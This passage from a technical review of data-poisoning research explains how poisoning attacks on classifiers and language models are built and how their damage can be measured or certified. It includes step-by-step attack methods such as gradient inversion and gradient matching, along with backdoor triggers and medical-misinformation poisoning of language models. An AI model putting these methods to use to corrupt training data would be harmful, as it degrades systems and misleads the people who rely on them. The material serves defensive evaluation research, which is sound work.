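Muñoz-González and colleagues adapt the two-level problem to an attacker who cannot see the victim's data:

```
choose D_p to maximise   L(D̂_val, ŵ)
where ŵ minimises the training loss on D̂_tr ∪ D_p
```

The hats mark substitutes. D̂_tr and D̂_val are the separate training and validation parts of the attacker's surrogate data, and ŵ denotes the stand-in model's parameters.

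They define this attack but do not run it. In their limited-knowledge experiments, the attacker lacks the victim's learning algorithm but still has the real training set. But the experiments show that a modest validation set can replace the inputs the attacker wants misclassified. With 400 validation emails, the attack raised the error of two linear classifiers on other emails to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. A small neural network's error rose to 25%. Results were similar in a second test on 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless programs, except that the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

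Guessing the learning algorithm wrongly could weaken the attack more. Poison made for one linear classifier worked about as well on the other but did less harm to the neural network. Poison made for the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. On handwritten digits, poison made for logistic regression had no effect on a convolutional network.

### An attacker who never sees the training data

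Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested an attacker who really does lack the victim's training data. They divided CIFAR-10 into training, validation and auxiliary parts, gave the attacker only the auxiliary part, and measured final accuracy on separate test images. Their most effective attack repeats four steps throughout training:

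1. Compute the gradient of the victim's loss on each auxiliary image, then the average and spread of these gradients. The average approximates the update that clean data would produce.
2. Choose a harmful gradient that differs from the average by a multiple of the spread.
3. Search for images whose own gradient comes as close as possible to the harmful one.
4. Add those images to the victim's next batch, the group of examples behind a single update.

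With plain gradient descent and 1% poison in every batch, training diverged in three of four runs, although every poisoned example was a valid image. Four runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, since the 95% interval for the divergence rate is about 19% to 99%. The result also depends on the victim's optimiser. When the same network trained with Adam, which rescales each update, 1% poison lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%, and the network reached its best accuracy in the sixth epoch instead of the fourth.

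The auxiliary images seem to have been a good substitute for the hidden batch. In another test, the victim averaged only gradients that lay close together and discarded the rest. This filter accepted over 90% of the poison at budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%, so the attacker must have estimated the spread of the clean gradients well enough to stay within it. But the accepted poison did not always do much damage.

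Bouaziz and colleagues also report that the size of the auxiliary set mattered little once it was large enough, though they give no figures. This is plausible because the attacker uses the set to estimate averages and spreads, and going from 5,000 to 10,000 images would reduce the error in those estimates by only about 30%. The victim's batch is also a small random sample, so even a perfect estimate of the average gradient would not match the batch's gradient exactly.

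In other respects this attacker is unusually strong. The attacker knows the model's current parameters at every step, controls a fixed share of every batch, and computes new poison each time, so they can adjust when earlier poison has less effect than expected. Someone who posts images online and waits for a company to collect them has none of these advantages. The experiment therefore shows that similar data can be enough for an attacker who knows nearly everything else. To measure how much using auxiliary images weakens the attack, a researcher would have to repeat it with the victim's actual batch.

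### When the substitute comes from another source

In both of those papers' experiments, the attacker's data came from the same collection as the victim's. A real attacker may have to use a different collection, and Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*. However, their attack targets privacy instead of accuracy, making it easier to tell whether a particular image was in the victim's training set.

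The attacker takes images of one class, such as planes, gives them wrong labels and adds them to the training data. To fit both these and the correctly labelled planes, the network has to memorise individual images, and it then responds differently to planes it has seen than to new ones. Chen and colleagues measure how well a membership test detects this difference by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training image scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The victim trained new final layers on top of a public pre-trained network, using 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 poisoned ones.

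The table shows how much the poison raised the AUC when its images came from CIFAR-10 and when they came from STL-10, another photo dataset that includes planes and cats.

| Pre-trained network | CIFAR-10 images, average of ten classes | STL-10 images, planes | STL-10 images, cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | +0.251 | +0.058 | +0.065 |
| InceptionV3 | +0.202 | +0.066 | +0.045 |
| VGG16 | +0.280 | +0.057 | −0.009 |
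| ResNet50 | +0.333 | +0.019 | −0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.314 | +0.019 | 0.000 |

The columns cover different classes, so they are only roughly comparable. The paper allows one closer comparison, for planes on InceptionV3, where the AUC rose by 0.234 with CIFAR-10 images and by 0.066 with STL-10 images. Changing the image source therefore removed more than two-thirds of the effect.

One likely reason is that the network could distinguish the two collections. If mislabelled planes look different from the victim's own planes, the network can learn the wrong labels without memorising the clean images. But in this attack the substitute images become the poison. An attacker who used STL-10 images only to score the poison might lose less effectiveness, but that would need a separate test.

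### What an evaluator's reference set needs

An evaluator who does not know the attacker's target needs a reference set that meets five conditions:

- The evaluator knows where each example came from and who labelled it.
- The attacker could not influence which examples entered the set or how people labelled them. A spam filter's reference set still has to contain real spam, which attackers wrote. But user reports would be a poor source of labels, because the Gmail campaigns falsified such reports.
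- Neither the examples nor close copies of them are in the training data. Otherwise the model may have memorised the answers.
- The examples resemble the inputs the model will meet in use.
- Rare groups appear often enough for the evaluator to score them separately.

The second and fourth conditions can conflict. Email collected five years ago is probably out of a current attacker's reach, but spam has changed since then. Recent email matches current use better but is easier for the attacker to tamper with.

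Even with a perfect reference set, an evaluator can measure only the suspect model's accuracy. Measuring the damage also requires a clean model for comparison. Researchers who made the poison can train one by leaving the poison out, but a company with suspect data needs an older trusted copy of the data or a second source large enough for training. Comparing the suspect model with last year's version would not separate the poison's damage from the effects of changes in the incoming email.

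### How wrong can the reference figure be?

Suppose the evaluator does have a clean control and scores both models on n reference examples. As in the earlier paired calculation, the measured damage is the average of a score that is 1 when only the poisoned model is wrong, −1 when only the clean model is, and 0 otherwise. It can differ from the damage in actual use because the reference examples are a finite sample and because they come from a different source. With probability at least 1 − δ:

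```
|measured damage − damage in use|  ≤  √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n )  +  2 × TV
```

The first term again comes from Hoeffding's inequality, this time for values between −1 and 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 2.7 points. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of labelled examples.

Suppose 5% of a company's email is in Portuguese, the reference set contains none, and the two sources are otherwise the same. TV is then 0.05. If the poison affects only Portuguese email, the true damage could reach 5 points while the expected measured damage is zero. The bound allows a gap of 10 points because the poison might also improve accuracy on the other email. Adding more reference examples from the same source would shrink the bound's first term but not its second.

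Nobody can calculate TV exactly for real emails or photographs. The bound is still useful because an evaluator can often estimate parts of the mismatch, such as the share of email in each language.

### Harm hidden in the average

Even when a reference set matches actual use perfectly, overall accuracy can fail to reveal a serious problem. Suppose 1% of the inputs belong to one group, and poisoning raises the error rate on that group from 5% to 35% without affecting the other inputs. Overall accuracy would fall only from 95% to 94.7%.

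In a random reference set of 10,000 examples, the poison would cause about 30 extra errors. This would lower overall accuracy by 0.3 points, or about one unpaired standard error, so an evaluator could easily dismiss it as noise. Among the 100 examples from the affected group, the same errors would lower accuracy by 30 points, or about 5.7 standard errors.

To find them, the evaluator has to score that group separately. An evaluator who doesn't know which group to suspect can divide the set into many groups and test them all, but must then require stronger evidence from each. With 100 groups, a standard correction raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.5, and this example would still pass. A group that makes up 0.1% of inputs would have only about ten members in the set, so the evaluator would need to deliberately collect more.

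Scoring groups does not help when the harm involves inputs outside the set. A reference set will rarely contain the image a targeted attacker chose, and clean examples do not contain a backdoor's trigger. The privacy attack described above would also be hard to notice from accuracy alone. In a version with correctly labelled poison, CIFAR-10 test accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 3.2 points, while the AUC rose by 0.09 to 0.26.

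### How many examples are enough?

Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and d is the share of examples that exactly one model gets right, the required number is:

```
unpaired:   n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
paired:     n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²
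```

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. An unpaired test needs about 8,150 examples per model, while a paired test needs about 3,900 in total if d is 5%.

| Share of examples that exactly one model gets right | Examples needed for a paired test |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 1,570 |
| 5% | About 3,900 |
| 10.4%, as expected if the models' errors were independent | About 8,150 |

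The evaluator will not know d beforehand, but can estimate it roughly by training two clean models with different seeds and counting how often exactly one of them is right. A poisoned model and a clean one may disagree more often than two clean models do, so it is sensible to collect some extra examples.

Detecting harm to a small group requires many more random examples. An unpaired test needs about 140 members of a group to detect a fall from 95% to 85% within it. If the group makes up 1% of inputs, a random sample would need about 14,000 examples to include that many, but the evaluator could collect the 140 directly.

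### Extracting a clean subset from suspect data

Some evaluators have no trusted source of clean data. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced video, where someone would have to monitor the filming and uploading to guarantee that the data is clean. These evaluators can instead look for clean examples within the suspect data.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, first tested whether people could build a clean set by inspecting images. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each 10% poisoned by a different attack, and hired 48 experts from three data-labelling companies to look for the poisoned images. The experts caught 91.67% of images with only a wrong label. They missed about 11% of images with both a wrong label and altered pixels, and more than 86% of those with altered pixels and a correct label. They also rejected about 9% of the clean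 images. At those rates, a set built from the images they accepted would be about 1% poisoned in the easiest case and about 9.5% in the hardest.

Meta-Sift, an automated method, relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data usually does badly on poisoned examples. It searches for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient steps. It repeats this with several models, applies random crops, rotations, flips and blurring to the images, and averages the weights. The examples with the highest average weight in each class form the clean subset.

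In the main comparisons, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, from CIFAR-10 and from collections of traffic signs, faces and larger photographs. Five older methods often did worse than random selection. On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift still worked when 40% of the images in the targeted classes were poisoned but failed at 50%, because it assumes that most examples are clean. Zeng and colleagues say it can reliably extract clean examples amounting to about 5% of a dataset.

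Meta-Sift also selected 1,000 clean images when the poison was altered to evade it. But the alterations sometimes disabled the attack. One backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to less than 10%. Those cases are weak evidence about whether an attacker could evade Meta-Sift and keep the poison effective. Another backdoor, BadNets, is better evidence for Meta-Sift because its altered version still succeeded about 90% of the time.

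### Is a sifted subset good enough for measurement?

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to supply reference data to defences, many of which fail if that data contains even a little poison. With one poisoned image among 100, one detector found 3.11% of the poison, down from 99.95%. After a removal procedure, a backdoor succeeded 13% of the time if the reference set was pure and 82% of the time if eight of its 1,000 images were poisoned.

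Measuring damage is less sensitive to impurity than that, but the error can matter when the damage is small. Let ρ be the share of poisoned examples in the reference set. In the worst realistic case, the poisoned model has learned all their wrong labels and the clean model predicts none of them. Each poisoned example then counts as −1, because only the clean model appears to make a mistake:

```
measured damage = (1 − ρ) × true damage − ρ
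```

If 1% of the reference set is poisoned, 1 point of true damage would appear as almost exactly zero. The risk is greatest when the reference examples come from the same pool as the training data. Removing the reference examples from the training set would help, but the model could still learn the same false pattern from the remaining poison.

A perfectly clean subset could also be unrepresentative. Meta-Sift favours images that keep a high weight when cropped, rotated or blurred. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the images it selects are more consistent than randomly chosen clean images, which may explain why two backdoor-removal methods worked slightly better with them. This would be a disadvantage for measurement, because a damaged model tends to get easy images wrong last, and unusual images from rare groups may never enter the subset. An evaluator who has even a small trusted set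 could check for this by comparing a model's accuracy on the trusted and sifted images.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) filtered clean subsets from fully available but poisoned training sets and gave them to defences that normally need trusted data. The number of successful defences rose to 35, 50% more than when the defences had a clean 5% of the training data. A filtered subset can therefore be more useful to a defence than a small trusted one, but results from defences do not show whether it also gives an accurate estimate of damage.

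*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* argues that a user who wants to identify backdoor examples with Meta-Sift should ideally know what share of the data is poisoned, and otherwise has to set a threshold by rule of thumb. This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to find all the poison than for someone who needs only 1,000 clean examples.

More seriously, *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a method's record in one training set-up may not carry over to another. The researchers tested Meta-Sift on victims who train only the final layers of a pre-trained network. Its selections included poison from three simple backdoors, especially on a noisy collection of house-number photographs. Their own method looks for images whose nearest neighbours stay the same from one layer of the network to the next. It selected 1% of each class, and the selection was completely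 clean in 212 of 225 tests. Their method was designed for this setting, so the comparison doesn't show that Meta-Sift is generally worse.

Because a 1% selection may be too small to measure damage, Zhang and colleagues also selected larger subsets. The highest contamination was 7 poisoned images among 2,012 (0.35%) when they selected 20% of the data, and 82 among 2,500 (3.3%) when they selected 50%. By the formula above, this contamination could hide about 0.35 and 3.3 points of damage, respectively. An error of 0.35 points would be tolerable for an attack that lowers accuracy by 10 points, but an error of 3.3 points could hide most of the drops in Lu and colleagues' 2022 benchmark.

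## Can a surrogate objective stand in for damage on unseen data?

A surrogate objective is a quantity that an attacker or evaluator can compute without the target data, and that should rise when the damage does. It avoids the need for a reference set, which someone has to collect and which is useful only if it resembles the inputs the attacker cares about. One well-studied surrogate is the loss on the victim's poisoned training set. An attacker can maximise this loss to build poison, and an evaluator can prove an upper limit on it to show that no poison does much harm. So far, this loss has worked better for evaluators than for attackers.

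### Replacing test loss with training loss

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies the most harm any attack could do to a given defence. Testing known attacks cannot establish this, because someone may invent a stronger one. The victim in the paper filters out outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The feasible set, F, contains every example the filter would accept.

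Let θ be the model's parameters, which earlier formulas call w. Let C(θ) be the model's average loss on the n clean training examples and P(θ) its average loss on the εn poisoned ones. For the model θ̂ that the victim ends up with:

```
test loss of θ̂  ≈  C(θ̂)  ≤  C(θ̂) + ε P(θ̂)
```

The approximation holds if the model does about as well on new examples as on the clean training examples. The inequality holds because a loss is never negative. The right-hand side needs no test data, and it is also what the victim minimises in training. The worst test loss that any attack can cause is therefore at most, approximately, the minimax loss M:

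```
M = max over D_p in F  of  min over θ  of  [ C(θ) + ε P(θ) ]
```

In the original two-level problem, the attacker and victim optimize different losses. Here the attacker maximizes the same quantity that the victim minimizes, so the problem becomes a zero-sum game.

M is hard to compute directly, but any single model gives an upper limit on it. Pick some θ. The victim's minimum cannot be higher than the value at that θ. Against a fixed model, the attacker can do no better than to put all the poison at the feasible point with the highest loss. So:

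```
M ≤ U(θ) = C(θ) + ε × (highest loss of any example in F under θ)
```

For example, suppose a model has a clean loss of 0.04, and no feasible example has a loss above 0.1. With 30% poison, U(θ) = 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.07, so M is at most 0.07 whatever the attacker does.

### One procedure gives an attack and a certificate

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm. Steinhardt and colleagues look for the lowest one by repeating four steps εn times:

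1. Find the feasible example with the highest loss under the current model, and save it as poison.
2. Compute U(θ) for the current model, and keep the lowest value so far, U*.
3. Work out how to change θ to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that example.
4. Update θ in that direction.

At the end, the saved examples form a candidate attack, and U* is the certificate, an upper bound on M. If the victim trains on the clean data plus the candidate attack, the resulting training loss is a lower bound on M. The gap between the two bounds is at most the procedure's average regret, which is how much worse its sequence of models did on average than the best single model in hindsight. This regret shrinks as the number of steps grows. When the gap is small, the attack is close to the strongest possible one as measured by the surrogate.

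The certificate limits test loss only under several assumptions:

- Test examples come from the same distribution as the clean training examples, and the model does not overfit.
- The filter removes no clean examples that matter. The calculation trains on all the clean data, but a strict filter discards some of it.
- The victim reaches the lowest possible training loss. This is realistic for a convex loss, which has no poor local minima. With a neural network, poison might lead training to a bad local minimum, where the loss is higher than M.
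- The poison cannot change which examples the filter accepts.
- Step 2 uses the true highest loss in F, or an upper limit on it. For a support vector machine with these filters, this is a standard optimisation problem.

An appendix supports the overfitting assumption with a concentration argument. If θ has length at most ρ and the inputs have length at most R, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all such models at once:

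```
|C(θ) − test loss of θ|  ≤  ρR × ( √(4/n) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) )
```

The bound has to hold for all such models at once because the attacker chooses the poison after seeing the training data. The earlier bound for K candidate poisons became useless when the attacker could design images, because K was astronomically large. This bound limits the models that poison can produce, so the number of possible poisons does not matter.

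The margin can still be large. The hinge loss can reach zero on an example only if ρR is at least 1. Even with ρR = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.028 for 13,007 training examples and 0.076 for 1,800, the sizes of two of the paper's datasets. The paper's certificates bound M without adding this margin.

Stronger regularisation keeps the parameters small, which tightens the margin, but it can also make poisoning more effective. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* reports that test error on Enron emails generally rose with regularisation when the victim filtered out examples far from their class average. The paper's explanation is that a more constrained model is less able to fit both the clean and the poisoned emails.

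### What the certificates showed

Steinhardt and colleagues tested an idealised filter that knows each class's true average and removes examples too far from it. They used two datasets, MNIST-1-7 (images of the digits 1 and 7) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so if the average loss is at most 0.07, the error is at most 7%.

| Dataset | Averages the filter uses | Poison | Highest test error from the attacks | Certificate |
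|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | At most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | At most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB film reviews | True | 3% | 23%, up from 12% | Far above the attack |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 40%, up from 1% | Not close to the oracle's 7% |
| Dogfish | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 22%, up from 1% | Not close to the oracle's 10% |

On the two image datasets, the candidate attack, which optimises a surrogate objective, did more damage than gradient ascent on the test loss itself. Gradient ascent seemed to get stuck in local optima. A surrogate that is easy to optimise can therefore produce a stronger attack than the true objective. The candidate attack did not use the test set, so its test error measures damage on unseen data.

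The certificate was much less informative for text. A real review contains whole numbers of words, but the upper limit allows fractions, so it includes attacks that no real attacker could carry out. The IMDB data also have 89,527 features, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to build harmful examples that the filter accepts.

In the last two rows of the table, the poison can influence the filter. Poisoned images shift the estimated class averages, and the filter then accepts images it would otherwise have rejected. The 7% certificate does not cover this case. MNIST-1-7 still looked safe with up to 5% poison, with a training loss of at most 0.12. But the calculation behind that figure samples some of the attacker's options at random, so it could miss the worst one.

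### When the surrogate rises and the damage does not

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.10 on both clean training data and test data. An attacker adds 3% poison that the model does not fit at all, with a loss of 5 on each poisoned example:

```
surrogate = 0.10 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.25
test loss = 0.10
```

The surrogate has more than doubled, but the poison has done no harm. The value 0.25 is still correct as a certificate, because the test loss is below it, but it is misleading as a score for the attack. The surrogate can also rank attacks wrongly. A second poison that raised the clean loss to 0.18, with a loss of 1 on its own examples, would score only 0.21, even though it is the only one of the two that causes harm.

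This failure is most likely at small budgets. In this example, ignoring the poison adds 0.15 to the victim's training loss, so the model will fit the poison only if doing so raises the rest of the loss by less than 0.15. With 30% poison, ignoring it would add 1.5. Steinhardt and colleagues found that their models fitted the poison almost perfectly except at small budgets, and in those cases the surrogate was close to the clean loss.

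Lu and colleagues compared the two objectives in their 2022 benchmark. They ran their TGDA attack once to maximise the loss on separate validation images and once with the zero-sum objective, which uses the loss on the clean and poisoned training data together. The table gives the damage, in percentage points, that 3% poison caused on MNIST test images. It includes Steinhardt and colleagues' older min-max attack, which also has a zero-sum objective.

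| Victim | TGDA, validation loss | TGDA, zero-sum | Older min-max attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.02 | 2.55 |
| Small neural network | 1.50 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | −0.42 | −0.42 |

Calculus helps explain the middle column. A change in the poison can affect the attacker's objective directly, or indirectly by changing the trained model. If the objective is a validation loss, the whole effect is indirect. The indirect effect on the zero-sum objective is zero once training has finished, because the victim has already minimised that same quantity. The attacker can then use the gradient only to raise the loss on the poisoned examples themselves, which is how the surrogate rose to 0.25 in the example above.

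The zero-sum objective cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the min-max attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 points. One difference is that min-max can set its examples' labels, while TGDA keeps the original ones. The zero-sum and min-max accuracies are identical for the two neural networks. The paper may have reused the same runs, in which case the table contains less independent evidence than it appears to.

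The comparison also changes two things at once, since the validation objective uses different images and leaves out the loss on the poison. A third version of TGDA could maximise the loss on the clean training images alone. If it worked about as well as the validation version, the problem would be the poison term. If it failed, the problem would more likely be that the loss on training images is a poor predictor of the loss on new ones.

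### Aiming for a bad model

Another approach is to choose a harmful model first and then look for poison that leads the victim to learn it. Koh and colleagues did this with the decoy parameters described earlier. They gave wrong labels to test examples that were hard for the clean model, added copies of them to the clean data, and trained each decoy on the mixture. On Enron, this produced 99 candidates. They discarded any with both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another candidate, which left 48.

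Decoys can correct the main weakness of the min-max attack. With decoys, the attack selects poison that has a high loss under the current model but a low loss under the decoy, so the victim can reduce its training loss by moving towards the decoy. Against a filter that removes high-loss examples, the older attack raised the Enron error to only 10.0%. The improved version raised it to 19.0% even without the test emails, which suggests that decoys help a lot.

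Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, add poison one example at a time. At each step, they train a model on the clean data plus the poison so far, then add the example whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target model. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, they prove that the victim's model approaches any target that training could produce. The guarantee concerns the distance to the target, so to cause damage on unseen data, the attacker needs a target that performs badly on such data.

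Even then, a smaller distance does not always mean more damage. Suya and colleagues report that their attack came closer than Koh and colleagues' KKT attack to every target they tried. But in one test on 1s and 7s, where the target model had 83.3% accuracy, the KKT attack lowered the victim's accuracy to 82.7%, while the new attack lowered it only to 85.9%. With 2,163 test images, the difference between the two attacks is about 2.9 unpaired standard errors. The new attack also did most of its damage late, since accuracy had fallen only from 98.9% to 97.3% after 60% of its poison was added.

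Similarly, Koh and colleagues found that attacks sometimes did more damage when they aimed for a very harmful decoy and fell short than when they exactly reached a milder one.

Harmful targets are harder to find for neural networks. When Lu and colleagues added as many wrongly labelled examples as there were clean ones, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on the small network and 0.07 on the convolutional one, so a model trained that way is not a useful target. Gradient Cancelling avoids this problem by changing the network's parameters directly. As described earlier, however, the retrained victim lost less than a third as much accuracy as the target did.

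### Matching gradients and estimating influence

The Witches' Brew attack uses neither a decoy nor repeated retraining. Geiping and colleagues take one trained clean model and minimise:

```
B = 1 − cosine( gradient on the target with the wrong label,
                sum of the gradients on the poisoned images )
```

B is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction. Computing it requires the target image, the poisoned images and one trained model, but not the rest of the training data. The attack runs the search from several random starting points and keeps the poison with the lowest B.

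According to their theory, training on the poison will also push the target towards the wrong label if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the training steps are small enough. But the attack checks the alignment only on the one clean model, and the victim's parameters will be different. Keeping the poison with the lowest B also favours one that happens to suit that model. An attacker could reduce this bias by using a newly trained model to choose among the finished poisons.

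Lu and colleagues' results suggest that an indiscriminate attack can lose nearly all its effect when it is optimized against a fixed model. When they stopped updating the working model during the TGDA attack, the damage fell from 2.79 to 0.05 points on logistic regression and from 1.50 to 0.02 on the small network. Witches' Brew works despite its fixed model, perhaps because changing one prediction takes a smaller change to the network.

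An influence estimate predicts how a small change to a poisoned example would change the loss on chosen target examples. It multiplies the gradient of the loss on the target examples, the inverse of the training loss's curvature, and the effect of the change on the poisoned example's gradient. The estimate replaces retraining but still needs the target data or a validation set. It is accurate only for small changes. It also does not work well with the ordinary hinge loss, whose curvature is zero almost everywhere, so Koh and colleagues used a smoothed version.

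Their Enron results show that an influence-based attack can depend heavily on the victim's settings. They made poison for one level of regularisation, then reduced the level to a tenth. Against the filter based on class averages, test error under the influence attack fell below 10%, while under the min-max attack with decoys it still reached 22%.

An experiment on neural networks adds indirect evidence. Lu and colleagues removed the 3% of training examples with the highest estimated influence, roughly the number that were poisoned. This reduced TGDA's damage to the small network only from 1.50 to 1.48 points. Either the estimates did not identify the harmful examples, or the poisoned examples do their harm collectively and no single one stands out.

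| Surrogate | What it reads | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on clean and poisoned training data | Training data and the feasible set | The victim fits the poison, and training loss is close to test loss |
| Distance to decoy or target parameters | Training data and a harmful model, which someone has to find using other examples | Getting closer to that model does more harm |
| Gradient matching | The target, the poison and a trained model | The gradients stay aligned during the victim's training |
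| Influence estimate | Target or validation data, training data and the current model | Small changes predict the effect of large ones |

### How well do surrogates predict damage?

For linear models, the choice between these surrogates may matter less than the choice of dataset. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the influence, KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks with 3% poison and no filter. The four attacks usually did similar damage on the same dataset. Across datasets, the strongest attack raised a support vector machine's error by less than 4 percentage points on digit pairs such as 6 and 9, by about 9 on Dogfish, and by over 30 on Enron.

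They argue that a dataset is harder to poison when its classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker has limited room to place examples. An evaluator can estimate these properties without running an attack. The properties largely explain why some datasets are harder to poison than others, but that doesn't mean they can predict which of two poisons would do more damage on the same dataset.

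The surrogate matters much more for neural networks. In the 2025 metagradient comparison described earlier, an attack that computed the gradient of the validation loss through the whole training run did far more damage than Gradient Cancelling, which aims for target parameters. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the surrogate may not explain the whole difference in damage.

Two studies from 2026 tested predictions on many attacks. In one, Xu and colleagues' measure of how reliably clean models classify a target predicted the success of Bullseye Polytope much better than that of Witches' Brew, so a surrogate that works for one attack may be nearly useless for another. In the other, Muhamed and colleagues used their predictor only to shortlist poison sets and then measured each set's success directly, which limits the harm from a bad prediction.

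### How to test a surrogate

A good surrogate has to rank poisons by the damage they do on sealed test data, and it has to keep ranking them correctly after an attacker has optimised it. An evaluator could check both as follows:

1. Make many poison sets with the same budget, using several methods and stopping some of the searches early so that the sets vary in strength.
2. Compute the surrogate for each set without using the test data.
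3. Train new victims on each set and measure the damage on the sealed test set.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the surrogate and the damage.
5. Optimise the surrogate, saving the poison at several points along the way, and measure the damage from each saved version.

The fifth step is necessary because a surrogate can work on ordinary poisons and fail on optimised ones. Suppose the first batch contains sets of examples with different numbers of random wrong labels. More wrong labels will probably raise both the training loss and the test error, so the zero-sum surrogate will correlate with test error. An optimiser can then raise the surrogate by finding examples that the victim will never fit, which may not raise test error, and the correlation from the first batch won't reveal this.

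The correlation estimate is also imprecise when there are few poison sets. With 30 sets and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. Noise in the measured damage also lowers the correlation. If the true damage varies between sets with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and each measurement has an independent error of the same size, even a perfect surrogate would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured damage. Evaluators should therefore train several victims per set and include some poisons that do substantial harm.

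A surrogate that fails this test can still help an attacker find strong poison, as long as someone measures the damage separately.

### Why a certificate needs no test set

An attack's score describes one poison that the attacker chose after looking at some data, so the evaluator has to check the score on new examples in case the poison fits that data by chance. A certificate doesn't need this check because it covers every poison in the feasible set, and the concentration margin covers every model those poisons could produce.

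The procedure keeps the lowest U(θ) it finds. This selection introduces no bias, because every U(θ) is a valid upper bound on M, so the lowest one is too. Picking the highest of several noisy attack scores, however, can overstate the damage, because noise may have raised that score.

A certificate still needs clean training data from the right distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend theirs for comparing defences at the design stage, when researchers can use datasets they know are clean. A company with a poisoned training set cannot compute C(θ), because it does not know which examples are clean. A test set can also help check the certificate's assumptions. If the measured error is clearly above the certified limit, at least one assumption is wrong, but an error below the limit does not prove that all the assumptions hold.

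Certificates can also be narrower. The 2020 paper by Suya and colleagues gives a lower limit on the number of poisoned examples needed to produce a particular model. For one group in a census dataset, their attack used 1,866 examples and the lower limit was about 1,667, so no attack could have produced the same model with many fewer. But an attacker who only wants to harm that group could aim for a different model, which might need fewer poisoned examples.

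## How is damage from poisoned language-model training data tested independently?

Damage to a poisoned classifier can be measured as a drop in accuracy on one set of labeled examples. A language model has no single equivalent measure, because people ask it for medical advice, computer code and stories, and most requests have many acceptable answers. Developers measure a model's average error in predicting held-out text, but a backdoor that changes the replies to one phrase would hardly affect that average. The harm may appear only on prompts that concern one subject or contain a trigger.

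Scoring is also harder because evaluators often use a second language model, called a judge, to classify each answer as harmful or not, and the judge makes mistakes. Public benchmarks avoid this problem by using questions with fixed answers, but a model's web training data may include those questions and answers. If both the clean and the poisoned model have memorized the answers, the benchmark can hide damage.

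### Prompts, tasks, triggers and judges

Held-out prompts are the language-model version of a held-out test set. They need to differ from the prompts used in the attack by more than wording. "Is the measles vaccine safe for my baby?" and "Should my baby have the measles vaccine?" are near-duplicates, so the evaluator should hold out whole topics. The evaluator should also hold out templates, which are sentence patterns with a slot for the topic.

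A held-out task is a kind of request that does not appear in the poisoned data, such as a request for a short story when the poisoned examples all ask for lists of numbers. A held-out trigger can be a phrase that resembles the real trigger but should not activate the backdoor, which tests how precise the backdoor is. To test whether the method works with triggers in general, the evaluator must draw new triggers, as with image models.

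A held-out judge is one that was not used to make or select the poison. If an attacker tried many poisons and kept the one that a particular judge rated most harmful, the choice depended partly on that judge's mistakes. That judge's score for the chosen poison is then too high, for the same reason that a score on the attacker's validation set is too high.

### Medical misinformation that exams missed

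Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied harm in one field, medicine, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research team works. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that in one experiment the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 generated articles. Replacing this 0.001% of the text led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

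Carew, who summarised the study for clinicians, gives a P value of 0.038. If that comes from a two-sided test, the increase is about 2.1 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 9.3%. This is some evidence that a tiny share of false text adds harm, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Tangermann's headline describes the whole model as compromised, which goes well beyond this result. Carew also notes that the study used only one training dataset.

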